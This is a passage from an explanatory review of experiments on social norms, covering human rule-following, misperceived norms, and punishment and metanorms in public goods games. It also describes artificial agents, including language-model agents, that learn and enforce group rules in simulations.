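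Seeing how others behaved also changed what people did. After one attempt alone, participants repeated the task, either alone again or while seeing the recorded moves of up to six earlier players. Among those who repeated it alone, 77% waited. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered compliance by about eight percentage points, while seeing everyone wait raised it only slightly. When all six earlier players broke the rule, 55% of participants still waited. In a separate test, people who had seen violations also judged them less inappropriate, so seeing what others do can change beliefs about what others approve of.

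In the last set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues added the other two motives one at a time. A violation first cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, and then also carried a chance of losing all one's earnings:

| Consequence of breaking the rule | Waited | Would wait in all five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 27% |
| Donation cancelled | 61% | 39% |
| Donation cancelled, 10% chance of losing everything | 62% | 41% |
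| Donation cancelled, 90% chance of losing everything | 78% | 57% |

The 10% penalty barely increased compliance, and breaking the rule was still profitable on average. The 90% penalty made waiting the better choice for anyone who wanted money, and it raised compliance by 16 points. More than half of the participants had waited without any penalty. Penalties that other group members pay to impose are discussed later.

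### Expectations or respect for rules?

These results can support two explanations of why people comply. People may act on their social expectations even when they are alone, or many may respect rules for their own sake and would follow them whatever anyone else did or thought.

Combining their baseline experiments, Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23% of people follow the rule unconditionally and about 30% follow it only if enough others comply or disapprove of violations. They treat the 23% as a lower bound on respect for rules, presumably because people whose answers vary between scenarios may also respect the rule to some degree.

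But the 23% may also be too high. Each participant learned either how many people followed the rule or how many disapproved of breaking it, never both. Someone told that hardly anyone waits could still have assumed that most people disapprove of not waiting. A person who complied in all five of these scenarios might therefore have been acting on a normative expectation that the experiment did not change. Szekely and colleagues avoided this problem in their group game by telling participants both facts at once, and the traffic-light task could do the same.

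Participants may also have followed the rule because the experimenter announced it and presumably wanted them to. Gächter and colleagues reply that this is what they set out to study, since a rule is by nature a demand. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't settle whether participants obeyed because a person in authority expected it or because it was a rule, as the two always go together in this task.

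The public goods experiments suggest that respect for rules may do little for cooperation until somebody states the rule. Nobody told the 44 students in Zurich that they ought to contribute, and almost none of them gave unconditionally. The comparison is rough because the stakes and participants also differed.

Unconditional followers also limit how far compliance can fall. If the average answer to the five scenarios rises in a straight line with others' compliance, and everyone expects compliance to stay where it was in the last round, it settles just under 40%. By the same reasoning, contributions in the public goods game fall to 1.7 tokens out of 20, or about 8%. Compliance might stay even higher in practice, since 55% waited after watching six people break the rule. However, Gächter and colleagues observed only one or two decisions after people saw violations, and they warn that repeated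 exposure could reduce compliance further.

It may also matter who breaks the rule. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, tested this with 7,033 online participants and a task that involved no waiting, so impatience could not affect the result. Participants chose between two branches of a Y-shaped path, one worth $1 and the other 50 cents, and the stated rule was to take the 50-cent branch. They first watched seven earlier players choose. The experimenters had divided everyone into two groups according to whether they saw the dress in a well-known photograph as blue and black or as white and gold.

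When all seven players on screen obeyed the rule, 60.2% of participants followed it, compared with 54.5% when one of the seven broke it. Compliance fell by 8 points when everyone on screen belonged to the participant's own group and by 5.6 points when everyone belonged to the other group, but the difference between these two drops was too small to distinguish from chance. Although the division into groups was trivial, people in a pilot test favoured their own group about as much as Democrats and Republicans favoured theirs.

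If people comply because of what others expect, their own group's behaviour might count for more. One possible reason it did not is that participants saw all seven players as peers, since they had all done the same task for the same pay. Bicchieri and colleagues also note that nobody's identity or moral outlook depended on the rule. An insider who breaks a rule that defines the group, such as a gang's code, might have more influence.

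### When circumstances change

Most of these experiments last a few minutes, too short to show whether expectations outlive the conditions that produced them. Szekely and colleagues tested this with a 28-day game in which they changed the risk of loss halfway through. One population played 14 rounds at a risk of 0.9 and then 14 at 0.6, while the other played them in the reverse order.

The group faces a coordination problem at both levels of risk. If the other five members contribute 50 points each, a player who also contributes 50 keeps 50 for certain. A player who contributes nothing keeps 10 on average at high risk and 40 at low risk, so contributing is better in both cases. If nobody else contributes, a player can't reach 300 alone, and contributing is a waste. The change in risk therefore altered how much members stood to lose, but members who expected everyone else to contribute 50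 still had reason to do the same.

The researchers measured the strength of the norm by multiplying three scores: how closely members' expectations agreed, how accurate they were, and how narrow a range of payments they allowed. Random answers would have scored 0.42. The average score was 0.80 at high risk and 0.72 at low risk. Groups reached the 300-point threshold in 75% of high-risk rounds and 48% of low-risk rounds.

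When the risk increased, average payments rose immediately to 52.3 points, about what the other population had been paying at high risk, and stayed there. When the risk fell, the norm changed more slowly. People paid 49.3 points in the first low-risk round, 2.6 more than the other population had paid in its last low-risk round. Their payments then declined by about a third of a point a day, a rate that would eliminate the difference in about eight days.

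This asymmetry fits the idea that a strong norm resists change, but the evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Members of each population met one another in constantly changing groups, so their choices were not independent, and the comparison is between only two populations, one playing in June and the other in September. A simpler possible explanation is that players have an urgent reason to contribute more when the danger increases, whereas a player who contributes too much after it recedes loses only a few points and may take longer to notice.

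Vriens and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the experiment with new participants from the same population during the first wave of Covid-19. They mostly did not find that the threat of disease strengthened cooperation and norms, although they had reason to expect it. Participants paid about as much as those in 2018 and had similar views on how much one should pay, and groups were about as successful in reaching the threshold. FORRT's *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. A danger outside the game seems to have had much less effect than a change in the risk that players faced within it.

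A persistent norm is not always good for the group. Szekely and colleagues ask what would happen if the risk fell below one half. At a risk of 0.4, six players who each pay 50 points keep 50, while six who pay nothing keep 60 on average. If a norm of paying survived such a change, it would make everyone worse off, and anyone who kept paying because the others did would help maintain it.

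## How people and machines learn what is expected

The people who kept paying after the danger receded might all have preferred to stop, without knowing that the others did too. Someone willing to do what a group expects can still get it wrong if they don't know what that is.

### Knowing a rule and knowing that others know it

A player in the running example may know of a rule that everyone should contribute 100 tokens but think the other three ignore it. Or all four may accept the rule and correctly believe that the others do too, while none of them is sure that the others believe this. The rule is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Lewis gave the first explicit analysis of the idea in 1969, although Hume had already argued that people can't maintain a convention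 unless they know what to expect from one another.

Suppose all four players know the rule and have a sensitivity of k = 4 in Bicchieri's formula. Each then prefers to contribute if they think there is at least a 42% chance that all three others will. But every player underestimates the others, and thinks each of them has only a 60% chance of contributing. They therefore put the chance that all three will contribute at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so all four withhold and end with 100 tokens instead of 150. Each then sees the others contribute nothing, which seems to confirm their low expectations.

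The experimenter could tell each player privately that all four would contribute if they expected the others to. This may not be enough, because each player still has to guess whether the others were told too, and anyone who wasn't will presumably withhold again. Announcing it to all four in the same room removes that doubt.

| How players learn that all four are willing | Chance they give to all three others contributing | Result |
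|---|---|---|
| They don't learn it | 22% | All withhold |
| Privately, each thinking every other player 70% likely to have heard | At most 34% | All withhold |
| Together, in one room | Close to 100% | All contribute |

Everyone withholding is still an equilibrium after the public announcement, but the players no longer have much reason to expect it. They also don't need to work through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. A player with k = 4 only has to be 42% sure, and philosophers have developed accounts of approximate common knowledge with weaker requirements than the full definition.

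*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), by Kyle Thomas, the psychologist Steven Pinker and two colleagues, tested whether people notice the difference between private and public information. Participants played bakers and butchers, who could work separately or risk making hot dogs and buns to sell together. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, in the private-knowledge condition a messenger told only the baker the day's price. In the shared-knowledge condition, the messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone. Thomas reported that about 15% of people tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge.

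Neither the baker nor the butcher could gain by letting the other down. The experiment therefore shows that public information, such as a loudspeaker announcement, helps people who already want to cooperate. It would not necessarily persuade a player who would rather free ride.

### A norm that most people misjudged

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that men in Riyadh, the Saudi capital, often misjudged their peers' views on women working. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 and brought them together in sessions of 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the 29 others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses of how many others in the session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low. The typical error was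 modest, averaging about 7 percentage points too low among men who agreed with the statement and 11 among men who disagreed.

Half of the men then learned the true figure for their session. At the end, each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the men who had seen the figure chose the app, compared with 23% of those who had not. The increase came from men who had guessed too low.

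Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again. About 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others, and about 6% said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The informed men's wives were not significantly more likely to be working outside the home, but the sample was too small to rule out an increase.

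The men might have claimed to approve because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national survey of about 1,500 men by asking some of them only how many statements on a list they supported, so nobody could tell whether a particular man supported women working. Support measured this way was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

Learning the figure also influenced women's job choices. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between telephoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of those who received only the offer, 18% chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among those who also learned that 82% of young married men approved of women working outside the home.

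In the Riyadh sessions, only half of the men in each room received the true figure, so it was not common knowledge, but it still changed what the men who received it did. A man who fears his neighbours' disapproval only needs to know what they think, because he loses nothing if their wives stay at home. In a public goods game, it also matters what the other players have heard, because each player needs the others to act as well.

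People may approve of something in general and still have reservations about it. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate others' support for women working. But it found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

### What corrections can achieve

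Climate action is closer to the public goods game, since one person's sacrifice achieves little unless many others make it too. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, surveyed 8,000 American adults, of whom 6,000 took part in an experiment. Each participant divided $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming, and the researchers paid out the choices of a random few. In the survey, 79% said that Americans should try to fight global warming, but respondents guessed, on average, that 61% would say so. People who learned the true figure gave $16 (6.3%) more. People who learned instead that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming gave $12 more. Both corrections raised donations most among people who doubted the existence or danger of climate change.

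Later studies found smaller effects. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 3,653 participants in 11 countries real polling figures on how many people accept that climate change is happening and human-caused. Participants in every country had underestimated this share, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. But seeing the figures made them only slightly more willing to voice their opinion, if at all, and did little else to promote climate action.

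In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues (2026) showed half of their 2,801 German participants a page of polling results. Two weeks later, those people still gave higher estimates of public support, but their own attitudes and intentions had barely changed. Germans' estimates were also already fairly accurate on average, according to the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little*.

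Barnfield and colleagues distinguish three ways such information could work. It could free people to act on a view they had been hiding, convince them that enough others will join in to make acting worthwhile, or persuade them that the majority is right. The Saudi results fit the first. Andre and colleagues' participants had little reason to hide a donation, so their results fit the second or third better, though the data don't show which.

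People may also approve of an action without being willing to pay for it. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, describes five experiments with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States, and Milligan (2026) reports the main figures in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*. In one experiment, 37% of participants said they would give 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, but only 4% did so when they had the chance. Participants guessed fairly accurately that 34% had said they would give, but they thought 23% had donated.

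Participants underestimated how many others would say they were willing to donate, but overestimated how many would actually do so. Telling conditional cooperators the actual donation rate might therefore discourage them, because fewer people contribute than they had thought. In the last two experiments, participants who learned that only 4% had donated did not report more willingness to give than those who learned nothing. Participants who learned that 68% were willing to donate did report more willingness. Neither message had an obvious effect on actual donations.

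Andre and colleagues found an effect on donations and Tiede and colleagues did not, perhaps because donating cost Tiede's participants more. They had to give up part of their own income, while Andre's American participants divided money that the researchers had offered them. An effect would also be harder to detect when so few people donate.

Tiede and colleagues suggest that many of these errors arise because people who are unsure of a percentage guess closer to the middle, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. That could explain part of the Saudi result even if no one was afraid to speak out. Bursztyn and colleagues found much larger errors among men who rarely discussed women's work with friends and relatives, but both explanations predict this, because men who don't discuss a subject also have less information about it.

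### Inferring rules from behaviour

People can learn about a norm by asking one another or reading a poll, but an artificial agent that joins an established group may have to work out the rules by watching. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that do this in a simulated orchard beside a river. The agents gain by eating apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so the group does better if its members leave some apples on the trees and somebody cleans the river. Three experienced agents follow five rules that a fourth agent has to learn.

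The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate rules, which the researchers generated by combining features of the orchard. It can't learn a rule that isn't on the list. Some are prohibitions, such as not moving onto someone else's square when it holds an apple. Others are obligations, such as cleaning the river if it is more than 30% dirty and you look like a cleaner. The learner gives each candidate a 5% chance of being in force.

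The learner then assumes that the other three agents may all be following one shared set of rules, and that they know exactly what those rules are. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this may be false, since the others could be unsure too. But the assumption means the learner doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about the rules, and can treat everything it sees them do as evidence about a single set.

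The learner updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to a hypothesis the better it predicts what happens. For each candidate rule, the learner calculates what an agent that wants apples would probably do if the rule were in force, and compares this with what the agents actually do. Suppose an agent passes a nearly bare tree and leaves the last apple. Suppose also that this restraint has a probability of 0.9 if a rule forbids taking the last apple, and 0.5 if no rule does. After n such observations, the learner's belief in the rule is

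0.05 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.5ⁿ).

| Acts of restraint observed | Belief that the rule is in force |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 95% |

Each act of restraint is weak evidence, multiplying the odds in favour of the rule by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If an agent takes the last apple, the odds fall to a fifth of their previous value (0.1/0.5), which cancels almost three acts of restraint. A learner that has seen ten acts of restraint and one violation is about 79% sure of the rule. The calculation treats every act as independent evidence, so the learner will be overconfident if the agents are copying one another.

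The learner also has to act on what it has inferred. Most of the time it plans how to collect apples, penalizing plans that break a prohibition. When something triggers an obligation, such as the river becoming too dirty, it plans how to fulfil that obligation and then goes back to collecting apples. To deal with uncertainty, it can obey only the rules it considers at least 95% likely. In the example, its belief after ten observations is just below 95%, so it would start to obey after the eleventh. Alternatively, it can select rules at random, favouring likelier ones, obey them for a while and then select again, which lets it try out rules before it is sure of them.

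Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built the willingness to comply into their learners, so their experiments are mainly about awareness of norms. They define a norm by how often everyone complies with it, which makes the learner's belief an empirical expectation in Bicchieri's sense. The update does not represent what others approve of.

After 300 steps, the learner had accepted 83% of the five real rules on average. Earlier systems that learned norms by trial and error needed millions of steps, although this learner had a list of candidate rules and a model of how the orchard works. It also accepted roughly nine rules that nobody was following, so only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. More observation lowered that share, which had been 47% a quarter of the way through.

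Some of the false rules overlapped with others on the list, such as rules about a river that is 30% or 40% dirty. Other false rules came from situations that never arose. The experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% dirty, and sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. It made the opposite mistake with a real rule that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them, and the learner often took failed attempts as a sign that there was no such rule. Its average belief in the rule reached only 40%.

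### How rules pass to newcomers

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether rules could persist after the agents that first followed them had died. Six agents lived in the orchard, two in each of three roles: cleaner, farmer and "egalitarian". Three of the agents knew the rules at the start. Whenever an agent died, a newcomer with a 5% belief in each candidate rule took over its role.

A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn it from all five of the others. The group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a new cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the other cleaner. The agents also obeyed random selections of rules, which they redrew every ten steps, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through. Newcomers then saw less evidence that the duty existed and were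 less likely to perform it.

In another experiment, three agents started without any established rules. They tried out possible rules and came to agree on a set, many of which served no purpose, such as a rule against moving while facing east. Each agent took the others' compliance as evidence that a rule existed, then followed it because of a built-in reluctance to break rules. The process resembles pluralistic ignorance in people.

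### Learning whose word counts

An agent that infers rules one at a time must start again when the rules change. Many human groups avoid this by accepting an authority, such as a chief or a court, that announces what counts as a violation. A newcomer who knows which authority the group listens to can follow a new rule as soon as the authority announces it. Because everyone hears the announcement, the rule can also become common knowledge, as the price of hot dogs did when it was announced over the loudspeaker.

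In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues (2024) designed language-model agents that learn which authority to follow. Their simulated village, Skymeadow, has one or more chieftains, who each announce at the start of every round which fruit the villagers should harvest. A language-model agent joins the village with only the instruction to be a good citizen. The other villagers are simple programs that all harvest the same fruit and criticise anyone who doesn't.

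Before it acts, the newcomer predicts whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It gives each chieftain a weight that reflects how well that chieftain's judgements match the community's. Suppose two chieftains start with equal weights, and the newcomer halves a chieftain's weight after every mismatch. If the first mismatches the community three times and the second never does, the second ends up with eight times the weight of the first.

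In one experiment, the villagers all ignored the only chieftain. The newcomer with the added module sometimes followed the chieftain when there was only one other villager, but had almost completely stopped when there were five. An agent that used the same language model without the module kept following the chieftain much of the time, despite the villagers' criticism. In another experiment, the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module chose the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every version, while the agent without it often failed to settle on that fruit, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

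Sarkar and colleagues ran each version only three times, and their villagers never disagreed with one another. A real newcomer may find half the group listening to one authority and half to another. The agents also received no payoffs from the harvest. The instructions stated that the village does better if everyone harvests the same fruit, so the newcomer faced a coordination problem and had nothing to gain from free riding.

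### A norm or a shared preference?

The likelihoods in the orchard example depend on what the agents would do if there were no rule. Suppose the last apples on each tree are sour and nobody wants them. An agent would then leave them with probability 0.9 whether or not there was a rule, and a learner that knew they were sour would still give the rule a 5% chance after ten observations. A learner that didn't know this might keep using 0.5 as the probability without a rule, and would become 95% sure of a rule that doesn't exist.

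More observations of the same kind can't correct this mistake, because a norm against eating the apples and a shared dislike of them lead to the same behaviour. The learner in the orchard largely avoids the problem because it knows what the other agents want. A newcomer to a human group would also have to infer what the others want, which is part of the wider problem of recognising which game they are playing.

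The distinction matters when circumstances change. If the next crop is sweet, a newcomer who mistook a norm for a dislike would take the last apple and break the rule. A newcomer who mistook a dislike for a norm would go hungry needlessly, and might criticise others for eating.

A similar difficulty arises in systems that use reputations. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, simulated a population whose members decide whether to give up something to help one another. Some always help, some never do, and some help only those with a good reputation. A central learning program observes a limited number of these decisions and chooses the rule by which members gain or lose their reputation. In early results, the program could sustain high cooperation, and its estimates of the population's strategies became less uncertain when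 it observed more decisions.

What a learner can infer also depends on which decisions it sees. Unconditional and selective helpers both help people with good reputations, so a learner can tell them apart only by seeing how they treat someone with a bad reputation. In the orchard, the equivalent test is whether a hungry agent leaves the last apple when it is sweet and nobody else is likely to take it. If the agent does, a rule explains its choice much better than a preference does.

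An experimenter could also change what the agents expect of one another, or remove their means of influencing one another, as Anagnou and Salge propose. A newcomer usually can't do either, but it can watch what happens when somebody takes the apple. If the others left it alone only because they dislike sour fruit, they have no reason to object. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan didn't include punishment in their experiments, but they point out that it would give a learner both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it.

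## How sanctions keep expectations in force

Members who know a rule also need a reason to keep following it. In the running example, a player who is sure that the other three will contribute still gains 62.5 tokens by withholding, and somebody who cares little about norms will do so. The other players then expect less of one another and contribute less. Withholding in return would hurt contributors as much as the free rider. If the others can instead take more than 62.5 tokens from the free rider alone, the free rider ends up worse off than by contributing, and the others can keep expecting contributions.

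### Who pays for the punishment?

Suppose players see what each of them contributed and can then spend tokens to punish one another, with each token spent removing three from its target. Spending 21 tokens removes 63, which cancels the gain from withholding. If the free rider contributes in the next round as a result, each of the other three players receives 37.5 tokens more. One of them could therefore pay all 21 and still come out ahead, but would do better if someone else paid, since the 37.5 tokens arrive either way. Punishment is thus itself a public good, and a player who contributes but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider.

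The problem gets worse in larger groups. With 100 players and the same multiplier, withholding gains 98.5 tokens, so a punisher must spend 33 tokens to deter it. If the free rider reforms, each of the other players gains only 1.5 tokens a round from the new contribution. A lone punisher would therefore need 22 rounds to recover the cost, and a player who will never meet the free rider again recovers nothing. If all players were selfish, nobody would punish a stranger, and free riders would expect no punishment.

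### Punishing at one's own expense

Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested this prediction with 112 students in Zurich in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. The students played in groups of four for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to the group project returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In the rounds with punishment, students saw each member's contribution and could then assign punishment points to one another. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher one token, five points cost nine, and ten cost 30.

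Some groups stayed together, while a computer reshuffled the others at random after every round. Even in the stable groups, the screen listed the other members' contributions in random order, so nobody could build a reputation. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
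| Stable groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Stable groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In groups whose members stayed the same, 82.5% of students contributed everything in the last round when punishment was possible. When it was not, 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round.

The students seem to have anticipated punishment. When the experimenters first allowed it, after ten rounds, contributions rose at once, before anybody had assigned a punishment point. Students mainly punished low contributors. In the stable groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two-thirds of their earnings. Members who had not given all their tokens raised their contributions after 89% of punishments, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

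Punishment did not always produce a shared standard for how much a member ought to give. Stable groups converged on giving everything. Students in the reshuffled groups gave more than they would have without punishment, but their contributions stayed scattered across the whole range. The most common amount in their last round, 15 tokens, accounted for only 14% of choices.

In a working paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) suggest that people punish out of anger. Cooperators reported strong negative emotions towards free riders, which were stronger the less the free rider gave. Anger makes a threat of punishment believable because an angry person may carry it out even at a loss.

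### Costs and misdirected punishment

In the running example, punishing one free rider destroys 84 of the group's tokens, of which the punisher spends 21 and the free rider loses 63. Each round in which the free rider contributes adds 50 tokens to the group's total, so the group recovers its loss only if the free rider contributes for at least two further rounds.

Fehr and Gächter found a similar delay. Groups at first earned less with punishment than without it. Stable groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20% more in the last round. Reshuffled groups earned more only in the last two rounds, and the gain was about 10% at the end. The losses can also limit later contributions if members have to contribute from what they have left, a problem Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) study.

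A more serious objection is that people may punish contributors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities, using stable groups and a price of one token to remove three. Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Six of the cities show the range, again in tokens out of 20:

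| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in different cities punished free riders to a broadly similar extent. They differed much more in antisocial punishment, which is punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. It was rare in Boston, but in some cities students punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

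Revenge seems to be one cause of antisocial punishment. Students didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects, and students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. Antisocial punishment makes all punishment less effective, because a low contributor who expects to lose tokens whatever they give has little reason to give more and can't easily tell what the group wants. Low contributors did respond least to punishment in the cities with the most antisocial punishment.

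Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. They conclude that punishment benefits a group only when it already has strong norms of cooperation. A correlation across 16 groups of students can't establish that norms are the cause, but another experiment is consistent with their conclusion. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages and both together in a public goods game, and found that punishment increased cooperation when players combined it with a message about the norm.

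It is also unclear how often people accept a personal loss to punish others outside the laboratory. In these experiments, punishers are anonymous and pay a low, fixed price. In a village or an office, a free rider can often guess who complained and retaliate in person. The experiments therefore show that many people will punish when it is safe and cheap, but they are weak evidence of how often people do so elsewhere. Fehr and Gächter's own real-life example involves exclusion rather than fines. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate strike breakers, and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. Avoiding somebody is usually easier than fighting them, so second-order free riding may be less of an obstacle to this kind of sanction.

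### Punishing those who fail to punish

When punishing violators leaves the punisher worse off, a group might sustain punishment with a metanorm, a norm that those who fail to punish violations should themselves be punished. Axelrod, who ran the tit-for-tat tournaments, simulated the idea in 1986. Sengupta, Cranefield and Pitt describe and extend his model in *Generalising Axelrod's Metanorms Game through the use of explicit domain-specific norms*.

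Each of Axelrod's 20 agents has two traits, which range from 0 to 1. **Boldness** governs whether it breaks the norm. Before each decision, the program draws a random probability S that any given agent will see a violation, and the agent breaks the norm if its boldness is greater than S. **Vengefulness** is the probability that the agent punishes a violation it sees. The payoffs are:

| Event | Agent that acts | Agents affected |
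|---|---|---|
| Breaking the norm | +3 | −1 for each of the others |
| Punishing a violator | −2 | −9 for the violator |
| Punishing an agent that saw a violation and did nothing | −2 | −9 for that agent |

The program periodically replaces the population. Agents that score more than one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those more than one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change a trait.

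In the basic norms game, agents can punish violators but not those who let a violation pass. An agent that breaks the norm expects to lose 19 × S × v × 9 points to punishment, where S is the chance that any given agent sees the violation and v is the others' average vengefulness. If S is 0.1 and v is 0.5, the expected loss is about 8.6 points, far more than the 3 it gains. Punishment therefore deters violations as long as agents are vengeful. But the punisher loses 2 points each time it punishes, while everyone shares the benefit of deterrence. Less vengeful agents therefore score slightly better and leave more copies, and vengefulness falls until bolder agents score better. Axelrod found that the norm alone did not keep agents compliant.

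The metanorm gives agents a reason to be vengeful. With the same S and v, an agent that ignores a violation saves 2 points but can expect to lose 18 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 9, or 8.1, points through punishment by the other agents. If average vengefulness is only 0.1, however, the expected loss is 1.6 points, and ignoring the violation is the better choice. The metanorm can therefore sustain punishment in a population that is already vengeful, but may fail to start it where vengefulness is low.

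Enforcing the metanorm raises the same problem as enforcing the norm, since an agent loses 2 points by punishing another that let a violation pass, and loses nothing by declining to. Axelrod's model avoids this because a single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment. An agent that punished violators but spared those who let violations pass would do better than its neighbours, but the model doesn't allow such an agent. The assumption may be reasonable for people who punish out of anger, but it is harder to justify for artificial agents, whose designers could separate the two kinds of punishment.

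In Axelrod's program, the norm exists only in the code that determines when agents act, so the agents can't carry their traits into a situation with different rules. Sengupta and colleagues instead write three norms as explicit logical statements: nobody may defect, anyone who sees a defection must punish it, and anyone who sees a failure to punish must punish that failure.

Before acting, an agent compares two options, such as punishing and not punishing, and works out what would follow from each, including any norm violations. If only one option breaks a norm, the agent's boldness or vengefulness determines whether it chooses that option anyway. If both do, it picks the violation with the milder consequences. In 100 simulations of 100 generations each, agents always ended up with low boldness, so they mostly obeyed the first norm. Vengefulness varied more, and was sometimes lower than in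 Axelrod's results. The researchers suspect this is because their software made an agent punish either all the violators it saw or none of them.

Sengupta and colleagues then moved the agents, with the traits they had evolved, to a society where people can live on a plateau or on a river plain that sometimes floods. Plateau residents pay taxes to compensate flood victims, so the new norm forbids living on the plain, and a second norm requires plateau residents to punish anyone who does. This illustrates how agents could reuse their traits, but the researchers give no figures for compliance in the new society.

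Their agents also start with the rules of enforcement, which people have to learn. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* uses "metanorm" more broadly, for any informal rule about enforcement, and notes that these rules differ substantially between societies.

### Punishment can uphold almost any rule

Metanorms can sustain a rule whether or not it is useful. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

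Suppose four players start every round with 100 tokens each, and a rule requires each of them to destroy 50. Anyone who refuses can expect the other three to spend 10 tokens each on punishment, which takes 90 tokens from the refuser, so a player loses fewer tokens by obeying. If players who refuse to punish can expect the same treatment, each player will spend the 10 tokens when somebody else disobeys. All four therefore obey, and end every round with 50 tokens instead of 100.

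Since everyone obeys, nobody has to punish, and the threat costs nothing to maintain. Even if all the players hate the rule, they may mistake one another's obedience for approval. A player who alone stops obeying loses another 40 tokens, so the players can escape the rule only by acting together, for example by choosing a different system of sanctions, which a later section discusses. This argument applies to rules already in force, and doesn't imply that harmful rules are as likely to arise as useful ones.

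### Practising enforcement on a pointless rule

Many rules, such as what colour to wear to a funeral, have no direct effect on anyone's material well-being. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found that such rules can help artificial agents learn to enforce useful ones. They trained populations of 12 reinforcement-learning agents to collect berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate it, every further berry became worth only 1 point to that agent. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which kind was poisonous.

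The researchers compared three versions of the game:

1. There was no rule about what to eat.
2. A rule forbade the poisonous berry. An agent that ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others.
3. A second rule also forbade one harmless berry, and eating it had the same effect on the agent's colour.

In every version, agents could give up 20 points to fire a beam that took 35 from the target. But an agent that hit a rule-breaker also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. An immediate loss of 35 points is much easier to connect with a particular berry than a delayed illness is.

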